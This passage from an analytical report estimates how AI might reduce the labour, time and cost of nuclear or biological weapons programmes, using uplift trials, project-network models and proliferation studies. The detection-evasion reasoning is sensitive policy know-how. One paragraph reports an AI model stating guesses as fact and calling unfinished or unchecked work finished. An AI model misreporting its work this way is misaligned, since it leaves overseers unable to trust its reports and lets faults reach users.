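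After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and some reduction in success, although they estimated about an 85 per cent chance that AI helped. For the whole sequence, the estimate from the same model is 1.3, with an interval that also includes no effect. Multiplying the 1.4 across three tasks, which gives nearly three, would therefore overstate the estimated effect on the sequence.

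The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish, nearly three times the actual figure. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. Its failure to find an effect is therefore much weaker evidence that there was none than it would have been if half the participants had finished.

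Labour per completion is another way to compare the two groups. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or 148 hours each. The AI group spent about 11,400 hours in total for four completions, or 1.4 person-years per completion, compared with about 1.1 in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two figures nearly equal, so four or five successes provide little information about whether AI changes the labour required.

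In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. This average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the full study period, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from faster work. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the core sequence as a whole.

The participants' behaviour helps explain why strong benchmark scores did not lead to finished work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, possibly because video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices struggled to notice the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became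 more confident that it would have helped them.

### Why the trial says little about a state team in 2026

Most trained biologists can already do these tasks. If 95 per cent of a state's technicians would succeed without AI, it could raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, and any other benefit would have to be time saved or better results on harder work. A trial that counts how many novices complete the tasks would not measure either. Hong and colleagues note that experts can judge a model's suggestions and ask better questions, and they contrast their results with reports of AI speeding up trained researchers.

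The trial also organised the work differently from a state programme. Participants could not ask a colleague for help, whereas members of a state team can, and some of what AI offered participants would duplicate that help. The trial left out buying materials, setting up the laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, which are among the jobs that take up much of a programme's labour.

The models have also changed since the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available for about the last two weeks. Anthropic judges its current models much more capable in biology, and they may make fewer of the errors that held the novices back. But the trial also gave reason not to assume that better scores mean better laboratory work, so measuring any improvement requires a new trial. Hong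 and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

### Evidence from ordinary research

Organisations that use AI every day provide evidence that a short trial can't, because their projects last for months and they have to deal with the consequences of mistakes. Anthropic, an AI developer, tracks whether its models have doubled the pace of its AI research. In September 2026 it reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, though it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration.

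If the same staff produced results twice as fast, each result would take half the labour. Anthropic's finding suggests that AI has saved it less labour than that, although its research staff use the models heavily and know them better than almost anyone. The finding is consistent with a saving of a quarter or a third. It doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because the company's staff, computing power and research problems changed over the same period. Most of the detailed measurements behind the finding are secret, so outsiders can't check them.

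Any count of the labour AI saves should subtract the time a team spends checking AI reports it can't trust. In June, Anthropic described problems from a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of those uses the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. After one software release, it told the engineer that everything looked healthy because it had searched for only one kind of error. People then had to investigate a fault that was already affecting users.

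Software is probably a favourable case for AI, since a computer can test many of the results within seconds. Anthropic expects models to do less well in real work than in well-defined tests, in biology as in software. It also found that getting the best scientific work out of models still takes expertise in both the subject and using the models. A weapons programme might therefore need fewer biologists but have to hire some AI specialists.

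### Nuclear work

All the trials above concern biology or chemistry, apart from Anthropic's records of its own software research. Their results don't carry over to a nuclear programme, which spends far more of its effort on designing, building and running industrial plant. AI might help more with that work than with growing cells, because much of it is calculation, or it might help less, because large physical systems take months to build and test.

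The US Department of Energy hopes AI will double speed and halve operating costs in civil nuclear power. These are targets, not measured savings. Even if a plant met them, an analyst would need to compare it with similar plants that had not adopted AI, because new equipment, new rules or a better manager could also have cut its costs.

A saving measured at a power station might not carry over to a secret weapons programme. The station's operators follow safety and licensing rules that the programme might ignore, so AI that cut the paperwork would save the station a lot of work without helping the programme much. The station also starts with a working design and experienced staff, which a new programme may lack. A better substitute would be an industrial project of ordinary difficulty that is new to the team, such as designing, building and starting up a small water-treatment plant. Researchers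 could count the engineering hours, construction delays and start-up faults with and without AI, and the work wouldn't teach anyone about weapons.

### A trial that fixes the outcome

None of the trials above estimated resource uplift, which requires holding the result constant and measuring how many people, how much money or how much skill each group needed to reach it.

Success rates alone don't show how many extra staff an AI system is worth. Suppose AI raises a ten-person team's chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent. If twelve people without AI would also succeed 60 per cent of the time, the system is worth two people. If it would take thirty people, the system is worth twenty. If no number of extra people would get the team to 60 per cent, because they all lack the same skill, the system is supplying something that hiring doesn't.

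An equal-output trial could use a harmless project that includes design, laboratory work, production and testing, such as making a kit that detects a common crop disease. Each team would have to produce three separate batches of 100 kits. An outside laboratory, unaware of which teams had AI, would check that every batch gave the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time. Requiring three batches would make the trial cover the work of making a device reliable, which a single good prototype would leave out. South Africa's engineers, for example, spent years on that work after they already had a device.

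The researchers would recruit scientists and technicians with several years' experience and assign whole teams at random to one of three groups.

| Team | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Four people without the AI system | The labour, money and time the project takes normally |
| Four people with the AI system | How much of each the system saves |
| Six people without the AI system | How much two extra people would have helped |

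All the teams would have the same equipment budget and the same access to other software, including rival models if the study was about one company's model. They could also buy advice by the hour from a panel of specialists. The number of hours they bought would show whether AI reduced the need for scarce expertise, which is close to the test in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

Teams with AI would need proper training. Hong and colleagues gave their participants four hours of training, and many of them made little use of the models' ability to read images. The hours of any team member whose job is to operate the model have to count as labour. In Anthropic's crop exercise, these operators made up half of each team.

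The main outcome would be the total hours a team worked before its kits passed, with a deadline of three months. Researchers would also record spending, calendar days and the hours spent on each kind of work. The analysis must include teams that missed the deadline and treat them as needing more hours than they recorded. If researchers averaged only the teams that finished, AI could appear to increase the hours needed, because weak teams that finished only with its help would do so close to the deadline and raise their group's average.

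The number of teams depends on how much their labour varies and how small a saving the researchers want to detect. A standard approximation for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln r)²

where n is the number of teams in each group, s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of labour, and r is labour with AI divided by labour without it. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real saving. If s is 0.6, an invented but plausible value, a slowish team uses about 1.8 times as much labour as a typical one.

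| Saving in labour to detect | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|
| One half | 12 |
| One third | 35 |
| One tenth | About 510 |

With 35 teams in each of the three groups, the trial would use up to about 120 person-years, compared with about 11 supplied by the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. At the invented price of $250,000 per person-year used earlier, it would cost about $31 million, which is a lot for an academic study but not for a government or a large AI developer. Missed deadlines would make the results less precise, so the researchers would need a pilot to choose a project that most teams can finish.

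A trial able to detect a saving of a tenth would be unreasonably expensive. If AI did save a tenth of the work, a trial of 35 teams would probably report no significant difference, even though that saving could be a thousand person-years in a large programme. The researchers should therefore publish the range of savings consistent with their data. A result such as "between a 20 per cent saving and a 10 per cent loss" would be much more useful to someone assessing a state than a statement that AI had no significant effect.

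The trial would still be much smaller than a weapons programme. Four people can talk to each other directly, and they face no secrecy rules, rival departments or pressure to please a ruler. The researchers could learn more about larger projects by recording when each team was waiting and for what, since total hours alone would not show this.

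## From faster tasks to a smaller programme

Even a good trial would measure AI's effect on only one small project, but a weapons programme combines many kinds of work in very unequal amounts. Estimating the effect on the whole programme requires separate calculations for labour, time and the chance of success, because AI can change one without changing the others.

### Adding up the labour

An analyst starts with the labour the programme would need without the AI system and divides it among activities, so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Each share is then divided by the activity's speed-up, meaning how many times as much work an hour of labour produces with AI:

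remaining labour = s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + sₙ/aₙ + c

Here, s is an activity's share of the original labour, a is its speed-up, and c is any labour that AI adds, mainly for checking its output. A speed-up of 2 halves the hours needed for the same result. A speed-up below 1 means people work more slowly with AI than without it.

The table applies the same speed-ups to two programmes and leaves out checking for now. All the values are invented. The first programme spends half its labour on building and running plant, while the second spends most of it on design and analysis.

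| Activity | Speed-up | Plant-heavy programme: share | Labour left | Design-heavy programme: share | Labour left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | 5 | 15% | 3.0% | 60% | 12.0% |
| Experiments | 1.3 | 25% | 19.2% | 25% | 19.2% |
| Construction and operation | 1.1 | 50% | 45.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Management | 1.5 | 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Total | | 100% | 74.4% | 100% | 42.4% |

The plant-heavy programme still needs about 74 per cent of its labour and the design-heavy one about 42 per cent, even though both use the same AI system. Knowing only that AI makes designers five times as fast is therefore not enough to tell whether it saves a programme a quarter of its labour or more than half.

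Better AI design tools would add little to the first saving. If design took no labour, the plant-heavy programme would still need about 71 per cent of its original labour. Raising the speed-up in construction from 1.1 to 1.2 would save 3.8 percentage points, more than the 3 points saved by eliminating design labour.

Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20 per cent of a project's time. Making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and no improvement to it could make the project more than 1.25 times as fast. The paper presents this as an argument against extrapolating from one stage, and notes that the gain would be larger if AI also sped up the others.

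Taking the arithmetic mean of the speed-ups overstates the labour saved. The mean of 5, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.5 is about 2.2, which would mean that the plant-heavy programme needs only 45 per cent of its labour. Weighting the mean by each activity's share lowers it to about 1.8 and raises the labour needed to 56 per cent, still far below the correct 74. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) explains the equivalent mistake in measuring computer performance. When the aim is to minimise a total, the right average is the harmonic mean, which divides before adding, as the labour formula does. With ten equal activities, even an infinite speed-up in one raises the harmonic mean by at most 11 per cent.

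The formula also works for money if the shares are shares of cost, as in the earlier estimates for the Manhattan Project.

### Work that grows, and staff who stay

The formula assumes that the programme does the same amount of work with AI as without it, but a director whose designers become five times as fast may ask for more designs. If the plant-heavy programme produces three times as many designs and runs a fifth more experiments to test them, it needs about 84 per cent of its original labour instead of 74 per cent. The extra work may improve the weapon or the odds of getting one, but an analyst who leaves it out will overstate the labour saved.

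Saved hours also reduce the workforce only if the programme can let people go or move them to other work. A secret programme may prefer to keep surplus staff because they know what it is doing. The number of guards depends more on the number of sites than on how fast people work there. AI therefore makes a 26 per cent saving possible for the plant-heavy programme, but the payroll might shrink by less.

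### Hours spent checking

Checking, the last term in the formula, can cancel part of the saving. Suppose that checking AI's designs takes 30 per cent of the hours that design used to take. The plant-heavy programme's total then rises by 4.5 percentage points, to about 79 per cent, and the effective speed-up in design falls from 5 to 2.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying what is wanted, breaking the job into pieces, verifying the results and correcting mistakes. In its simulation, AI handles a long series of decisions, 30 per cent of which are unfamiliar to it. People spend 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary system, and 0.36 with one that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of its own. Nearly all the saving comes from people spending less effort on correcting mistakes. Most of the remaining effort goes into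 telling the system what to do.

Liang chose the inputs himself, so the simulation shows what follows from his assumptions and doesn't measure anyone's work. Its most useful implication is that effort on checking and correction grows in step with the size of the job. If that is right, a large programme can't treat checking as a fixed amount of work. Liang expects the effort to fall sharply where a machine can test the results, as it can with much software. He leaves out physical work.

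Checking AI output can take up all the time that AI saves. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers worked on projects they already knew. They took longer on average with AI than without it, partly because they had to review and correct its suggestions. AI tools have improved since, so the trial is a poor guide to the size of the effect today, but it shows that analysts should allow for speed-ups below 1 (slowdowns), even among skilled users.

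### Why the calendar needs its own calculation

Every task adds to a programme's total labour, but not every task adds to its length, because different groups work at once. For example, a programme might have two parallel branches, one taking 12 months and the other 48, followed by a 6-month final stage that needs the results of both. The programme takes 54 months. If AI halves the time for the shorter branch, the programme still takes 54 months, because the final stage has to wait for the longer one. If AI takes only a tenth off the longer branch, the programme finishes 4.8 months sooner.

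The longer branch and the final stage form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets a project's shortest possible duration. The critical path can change as AI speeds up the work on it. If AI cut the longer branch by 80 per cent, to 9.6 months, the 12-month branch would replace it on the critical path. The programme would then take 18 months, and shortening the other branch further would save no time.

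One speed-up can save more labour than another but less time. Suppose 200 people work on the shorter branch for one year and 50 work on the longer one for four, so each branch uses 200 person-years. Halving the shorter branch saves 100 person-years but no time. Shortening the longer branch by a tenth saves only 20 person-years on that branch, but the programme finishes nearly five months earlier. Finishing earlier also saves the labour of people employed for the whole programme, such as guards and administrators. A hundred of them would work 40 fewer person-years in total.

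Some waiting takes just as long however fast people work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates a project's length by dividing the time AI can shorten by the speed-up, then adding the time it can't, such as the time cells take to grow. Its example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of physical work, 3 of which nobody can shorten. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project to 19.5 months. With mental work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, of which the fixed 3 months are 83 per cent. If only the mental work became 100 times as fast, the project would still take just over a year.

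The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper end of published results, many of them for single tasks under favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about them, and seven thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high. The researchers found large speed-ups more plausible for ethics approval and for writing papers. Secret weapons work would mostly skip those stages, so a forecast for ordinary research may overstate how much time AI would save a weapons programme.

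### Project networks

Real programmes have many more branches, so analysts need a computer to find the critical path. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Robert Harney, Gerald Brown and several co-authors built a computer model of a nuclear weapons programme, mainly to work out how other countries could delay one. In the model, the proliferator tries to finish a first small batch of weapons as early as possible, while an opponent with limited means tries to delay it.

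Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, set out the general mathematics. Every task runs from one milestone to another, and no task can begin until all the tasks leading to its first milestone are complete. The time between a task's two milestones must be at least

t − e + d

where t is the task's normal duration, e is the time the project manager takes off by spending more on it, and d is any delay the opponent causes. The manager has a limited budget for speeding up tasks, and each task has a minimum duration that no amount of money can reduce. With the choices on both sides fixed, the earliest finishing date is the length of the longest path through the network.

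Delay and acceleration enter this expression with opposite signs, so the same model can measure both. Skroch (2004), in *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, used such a model to find first the proliferator's best way to speed up the project and then the actions that would delay it most. To measure the time AI saves, an analyst would calculate the earliest finishing date with ordinary task durations and again with the durations expected with AI, then take the difference.

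The proliferator can change its plans between the two calculations. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a proliferator that sees what its opponent has done and adjusts to lose as little time as possible. A proliferator with AI would likewise adjust to gain as much time as possible. In the example with two branches, halving the shorter one saved no time because the plan stayed the same. If some of the people it freed could shorten the longer branch by three months, AI would save three months without directly speeding up any task on the critical path.

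AI may also change which technology is best. Suppose one route to a weapon takes 54 months and another takes 60. If AI shortens only the slower route, by 15 per cent, that route now takes 51 months and the proliferator should choose it, saving three months. An analyst would find no saving by looking only at the original choice, and a saving of nine months by looking only at the slower route.

Harney and colleagues estimated the earliest completion at two levels of resources. The same comparison can convert time saved by AI into resources saved. If a programme with AI and the smaller set of resources finished as early as one without AI and the larger set, AI would save the difference between the two sets.

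The calculation for AI is easier than the one for delay. With one technology and no opponent, the manager can find the best plan by solving a linear programme, which computers do routinely. Adding an opponent and a choice of technologies makes the problem much harder in the worst case, although Brown and colleagues solved their 2009 version in a few minutes on a personal computer. Estimating the inputs is harder than doing the calculation, because each task needs two durations, one with AI and one without.

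### The cost of a success

AI can also make a weapon cheaper to get by raising the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if each attempt needs as much labour as before. Suppose an attempt costs 100, in any unit, and has a 20 per cent chance of success. A proliferator that keeps trying will need five attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is 500. If AI raises the chance to 40 per cent, the average falls to 2.5 attempts and the expected cost to 250, although each attempt still costs 100.

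For one government that keeps trying, this calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same cost and chance of success. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A second attempt may go better because the staff have learned from the first, or it may fail for the same reason, such as a ruler who punishes bad news. In the extreme case, a 20 per cent success rate could mean that one government in five always succeeds and the other four never do. If each of the five tries once, the average cost per success is still 500, but any of the four could spend 5,000 and get nothing.

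Few governments could pay for an unlimited number of attempts. With money for two independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 36 per cent without AI and 64 per cent with it. For judging a particular state, the chance of success within its budget is more useful than an expected cost.

Small improvements in reliability can have large effects on a long project. In Liang's example, a job has 100 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of going right. If one failure ruins the job, it succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate at each step would raise that to about 61 per cent. A weapons programme can usually repeat a failed step, so most failures would delay it and use up material, and better reliability would raise its chance of success by less than in Liang's example.

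The same reasoning shows the danger of saving labour by not checking. Suppose the plant-heavy programme accepts AI's designs unchecked and keeps its full labour saving of 26 per cent, but undetected errors lower its chance of success from 20 to 15 per cent. If all its costs are labour, the expected cost per success is about 495, hardly less than without AI, despite the smaller workforce.

### One missing expert

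The labour calculations above all assume that the staff can do every activity and that AI changes only how fast they do it. They therefore don't measure the value of adding someone with a skill the staff lack.

Suppose a programme uses 1,000 person-years and has nobody who can work out why its production runs keep failing. Its chance of success is 2 per cent, so the expected labour per success is 50,000 person-years. The missing specialist would supply only five person-years, or half a per cent of the programme's 1,000.

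An AI system that made all existing staff 20 per cent more productive would cut the programme to about 833 person-years. With the chance of success still at 2 per cent, the expected labour per success would be about 41,700 person-years. A different system might save the staff no time but do enough of the specialist's work to raise the chance of success to 20 per cent. The expected labour per success would then be 5,000 person-years, less than an eighth of the first system's figure.

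An arithmetic mean of the speed-ups would hide this. Nematallah points out that if one of ten values falls to zero, the mean falls by no more than a tenth. A programme in which one essential activity had stopped would look about 10 per cent slower.

This is the best argument for a threshold based on scarce specialists, such as Anthropic's CB-2. But the effect is large only if the specialist is the only thing the programme lacks. A programme that could hire the specialist would save about what it would have spent on finding and paying that person. An assessor therefore has to look at the particular programme to know which case applies, whereas a trial can at least measure an average speed-up.

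### What happened in software

Software is the best place to see what happens when one stage of work speeds up, because programmers use AI heavily and leave records of every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

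With all the tools together, the number of commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 per cent. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases (finished versions for users) by only 30 per cent. Unlike the commit figure, the release figure leaves out the most autonomous tools, which can't publish a release themselves. For the interactive coding agents alone, the number of lines of code changed rose by 741 per cent, commits by 109 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

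If the developers' hours stayed the same, 180 per cent more commits would mean that each commit took about 36 per cent of the labour it used to, while each release still took about 77 per cent. Someone who measured only coding would have estimated a labour saving of 64 per cent, when the saving on finished software was 23 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the later human work of reviewing code, combining it and deciding when to publish. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human work, and found that neither substitutes well for the other. By their estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59 per cent if the human work there stayed fixed. After all five stages between code and release, the increase would be only about 9 per cent.

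That result is more pessimistic than Amdahl's law because the model assumes that programmers who finish early don't help with reviewing, though in practice some would. The labour formula makes the opposite assumption, that a programme can cut or reassign every hour it saves. A real organisation probably falls between the two. The model also implies that a modest improvement late in the process can raise final output more than a large one at the start. For a weapons programme, modest help with making a device reliable could therefore matter more than extensive help with a first design.

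More finished products also didn't lead to more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the number of ratings that new apps collected in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not increase. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt new tools just as they become busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. These developers' commits settled about 23 per cent higher, compared with 109 per cent for interactive agents, so being busier probably explains only part of the effect.

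The developers in the study adopted their tools by December 2025, and the effect of one tool, Claude Code, rose sharply when a stronger model came out. As AI takes on more of the later stages, the gap between coding and releases may narrow. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. Weapons work probably has tighter limits, since a plant, unlike software, can't be copied or tested in seconds, but no study has measured those limits.

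### Reporting a range

Every input to these calculations is uncertain, which a single figure such as 74 per cent does not show. It is better to give each input a range and carry the ranges through to the result. The table does this for the plant-heavy programme, again with invented values.

| Input | If AI helps little | If AI helps a lot | Labour left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design speed-up | 2 | 10 | 7.5% to 1.5% | 6.0 points |
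| Experiment speed-up | 1 | 1.6 | 25.0% to 15.6% | 9.4 points |
| Construction speed-up | 1 | 1.2 | 50.0% to 41.7% | 8.3 points |
| Management speed-up | 1 | 2 | 10.0% to 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| Added checking | 5 points | None | 5.0% to 0% | 5.0 points |
| Total | | | 97.5% to 63.8% | 33.7 points |

AI could therefore save about 2 to 36 per cent of the labour. The saving would reach either end of that range only if every input were at its worst or every input were at its best. If the inputs varied independently, and the labour left in each row was equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the saving would be between 12 and 27 per cent in nine results out of ten.

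That narrower range may be too narrow, because a stronger AI model would probably help with design, experiments and management at the same time, and would also need less checking. If all five inputs rose and fell together, nine results in ten would fall between 4 and 35 per cent. The analyst should say which assumption the range depends on.

The last column shows where better evidence would help most. Design speed-up has the widest range in the table, from 2 to 10, but it contributes less to the uncertainty than either experiments or construction. Another test of a model's design ability would improve the estimate less than a trial showing whether the construction speed-up is nearer 1 or 1.2.

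The table also assumes that the shares of labour are known. Using the design-heavy programme's shares instead moved the earlier result from 74 to 42 per cent, a change nearly as large as that from all the other inputs combined. When the shares are uncertain, a separate range for each type of programme is clearer than a single blended range.

The number of person-years saved also depends on the baseline, which is uncertain. Savings of 12 to 27 per cent come to between 180 and 405 person-years if a programme needs 1,500 without AI, and between about 2,200 and 4,900 if it needs 18,000. An analyst should give the percentage and the baseline separately, so that readers can replace either one when better figures appear.

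Time and the chance of success need their own ranges. For the example programme, the report might estimate that AI saves 12 to 27 per cent of the labour and 0 to 4.8 of the 54 months, and changes the chance of success from 20 per cent to between 15 and 40 per cent. The lower figure for success allows for errors that the staff don't catch. If all costs are labour, combining the extremes for labour and success gives an expected cost per success of between about 180 and 590, compared with 500 without AI. On those inputs, the programme would almost certainly need fewer people, but a working weapon might still cost more.

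## Whether a cheaper programme means more proliferation

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a weapons programme by a fifth. More states or groups will get the weapon only if the saving leads one to start a programme it would otherwise not have started, or to succeed where it would have failed. The saving alone doesn't guarantee either. Most governments that could pay for nuclear weapons have never tried to build them.

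### States that could and did not

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten more that are technologically advanced, know every stage of making nuclear fuel, and have not built a weapon. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons if the state decided to. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) measured it with a dataset of plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and found them in about thirty countries, three times as many as have ever built a nuclear weapon. Some of the plants were small, so the count overstates how many countries could have built a bomb quickly.

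A small, open programme costs too little to explain this restraint. At the lower estimate given earlier, $400 million for ten weapons over ten years, a country with a $100 billion economy would spend 0.04 per cent of its output each year. A larger, secret programme at $4.5 billion to $22 billion would take between 0.45 and 2.2 per cent. The upper figure is about the share of output that many countries spend on their entire armed forces, so cost could deter a government that needs to keep its programme secret.

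Other governments saw no use for the weapon. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." A cheaper programme would not have changed his view.

### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have tried to separate capacity from motive by comparing many countries over many years. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) sorted states by whether they had explored the option of a weapon, pursued one or acquired one. They used hazard models, which estimate how a state's circumstances change its chance of taking the next step in a given year. Economic development, which partly reflects capacity, was strongly associated with proliferation. An external threat, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, and weak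 ties to the world economy were also strongly associated with it, but these factors have more to do with motive or with what a state stands to lose.

Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied separately which states had nuclear weapons programmes and which possessed nuclear weapons. Security concerns helped to explain both. Technical capability also helped to explain which states had programmes, and economic capacity helped to explain which possessed weapons.

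Some later work puts more weight on capacity. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* uses data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology and finds that states better able to produce the weapon, through foreign help or their own industry, were more likely to get it. *Spreading Temptation* covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. Civilian help is the closest historical parallel to AI, since it was general and the suppliers did not intend it for weapons. The finding suggests that extra capacity matters most where a government already has a motive.

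*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) takes the other side, but both findings can be true. If civilian help doubled a state's chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, the relative effect would be large, but about nine in ten of the states that received help would still not have started one after a decade.

The type of government may matter too. Jo and Gartzke thought other scholars had greatly exaggerated the influence of domestic politics. Way and Weeks (2012) disagreed, finding that dictators who rule personally, with few institutions to restrain them, are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Hymans found that states of roughly this kind manage their scientists badly. If both findings are right, the governments most likely to pursue nuclear weapons are often among those least able to use extra capacity well, and AI would increase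 proliferation mainly by helping them finish their programmes.

None of these studies gives a number that an analyst could apply to AI. Few states have ever tried to build the bomb, so a handful of cases can determine a result, and many of the published correlations weaken when researchers change the other variables in the model. PNNL, a US national laboratory, built a forecasting model on Singh and Way's categories and had to test it on past years because so few states were in any stage at one time. The studies also measure capacity across a country's whole economy or industry, and cutting one programme's labour by a fifth is a much smaller change than the difference between a poor country and an industrial one.

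### Cost, exposure and the risk of being stopped

Some governments that held back in the past may still have wanted the weapon, but judged that they could not afford it, could not hide it, or would suffer too much if others found out. Debs and Monteiro quote Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, who said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it was satisfied with its conventional arms. Pakistan eventually built the bomb despite the economic risk he described.

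Other states can also use force. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025.

An invented case shows why exposure may matter more than cost. A government values a weapon at $10 billion, the programme costs $1 billion, and there is a 60 per cent chance that other states will discover and stop it, which would cost the government another $10 billion in sanctions and damage. On average it loses $3 billion by trying:

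0.4 × 10 − 1 − 0.6 × 10 = −3

If AI halved the cost of the programme, the government would still lose $2.5 billion on average. If AI instead lowered the chance of being stopped to 40 per cent, the government would gain $1 billion on average, and might go ahead where it had previously held back. Even with that lower chance of being stopped, a government that valued the weapon at only $1 billion would lose $4.4 billion on average, and it would hold back even if the programme cost nothing.

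The number of new proliferators therefore depends on how many governments are close to the point of going ahead, and nobody has measured that.

### What a smaller programme reveals

A programme with fewer staff, sites and purchases gives intelligence services less to find. If each employee had a one in a thousand chance each year of exposing the secret, by defecting, talking or attracting attention, a programme with 1,000 employees would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure each year. With 500 employees the chance would be 39 per cent a year, or 92 per cent over five years. If the smaller programme finished in three years instead, its total chance of exposure would be 78 per cent. In this simple case exposure depends on total person-years, and others would probably discover the programme even after a large reduction in labour.

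Staff are only one of the signs that can reveal a weapons programme. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium requires plant that can be large and can release detectable traces, so inspectors concentrate on it. Final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. If AI saves labour mostly in design, it makes a nuclear programme less visible at a stage that was already hard to see, but the enrichment plant remains as detectable as before. Allison and Herzog worry more about AI combined with new manufacturing methods, which could let a state make its own equipment and avoid purchases abroad that might reveal the programme. A biological programme has no equivalent of the enrichment plant, so a smaller staff could remove a larger share of the evidence.

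What a state gains from AI also depends on how it pursues the bomb. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes several approaches, including hiding a programme, sprinting openly for a weapon, and hedging, which means building the capability but putting off the decision to make a weapon. A state that hides gains most from a smaller workforce, while one that sprints gains most from a shorter schedule. A hedging state might use AI to shorten the time it would need to build a weapon after deciding to, and still not build one.

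AI also helps those trying to detect weapons programmes. Intelligence agencies use software to look for suspicious patterns in trade and shipping records. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is trying AI for remote monitoring. Allison and Herzog expect these tools to arrive more slowly than the ones proliferators use, because companies improve general-purpose AI for profit, whereas governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to broader inspection powers.

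### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race. One score, P, stands for the technology that helps a state build a weapon unseen. Another, D, stands for the technology that helps others detect it. P starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. D starts at 50 and rises in steps. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap between them:

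chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The formula never gives a chance below 10 per cent. One version printed in the article has a sign reversed, but the published results match the version used here. Allison and Herzog then assume that states begin secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, multiply that rate by the chance of escaping detection, and add up the results over ten years.

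They combine three speeds of AI progress with two detection policies. Under the ordinary policy, D rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. Under the ambitious policy, D rises by 12 points in year one and by 10 in each of years three and six, and the detectors also become more sensitive to the gap. In further runs, the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold once P is far ahead, because states that had held back see an opportunity. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

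| AI progress | Doubling time assumed for P | Ordinary detection | Ambitious detection | Ordinary, with extra attempts | Ambitious, with extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

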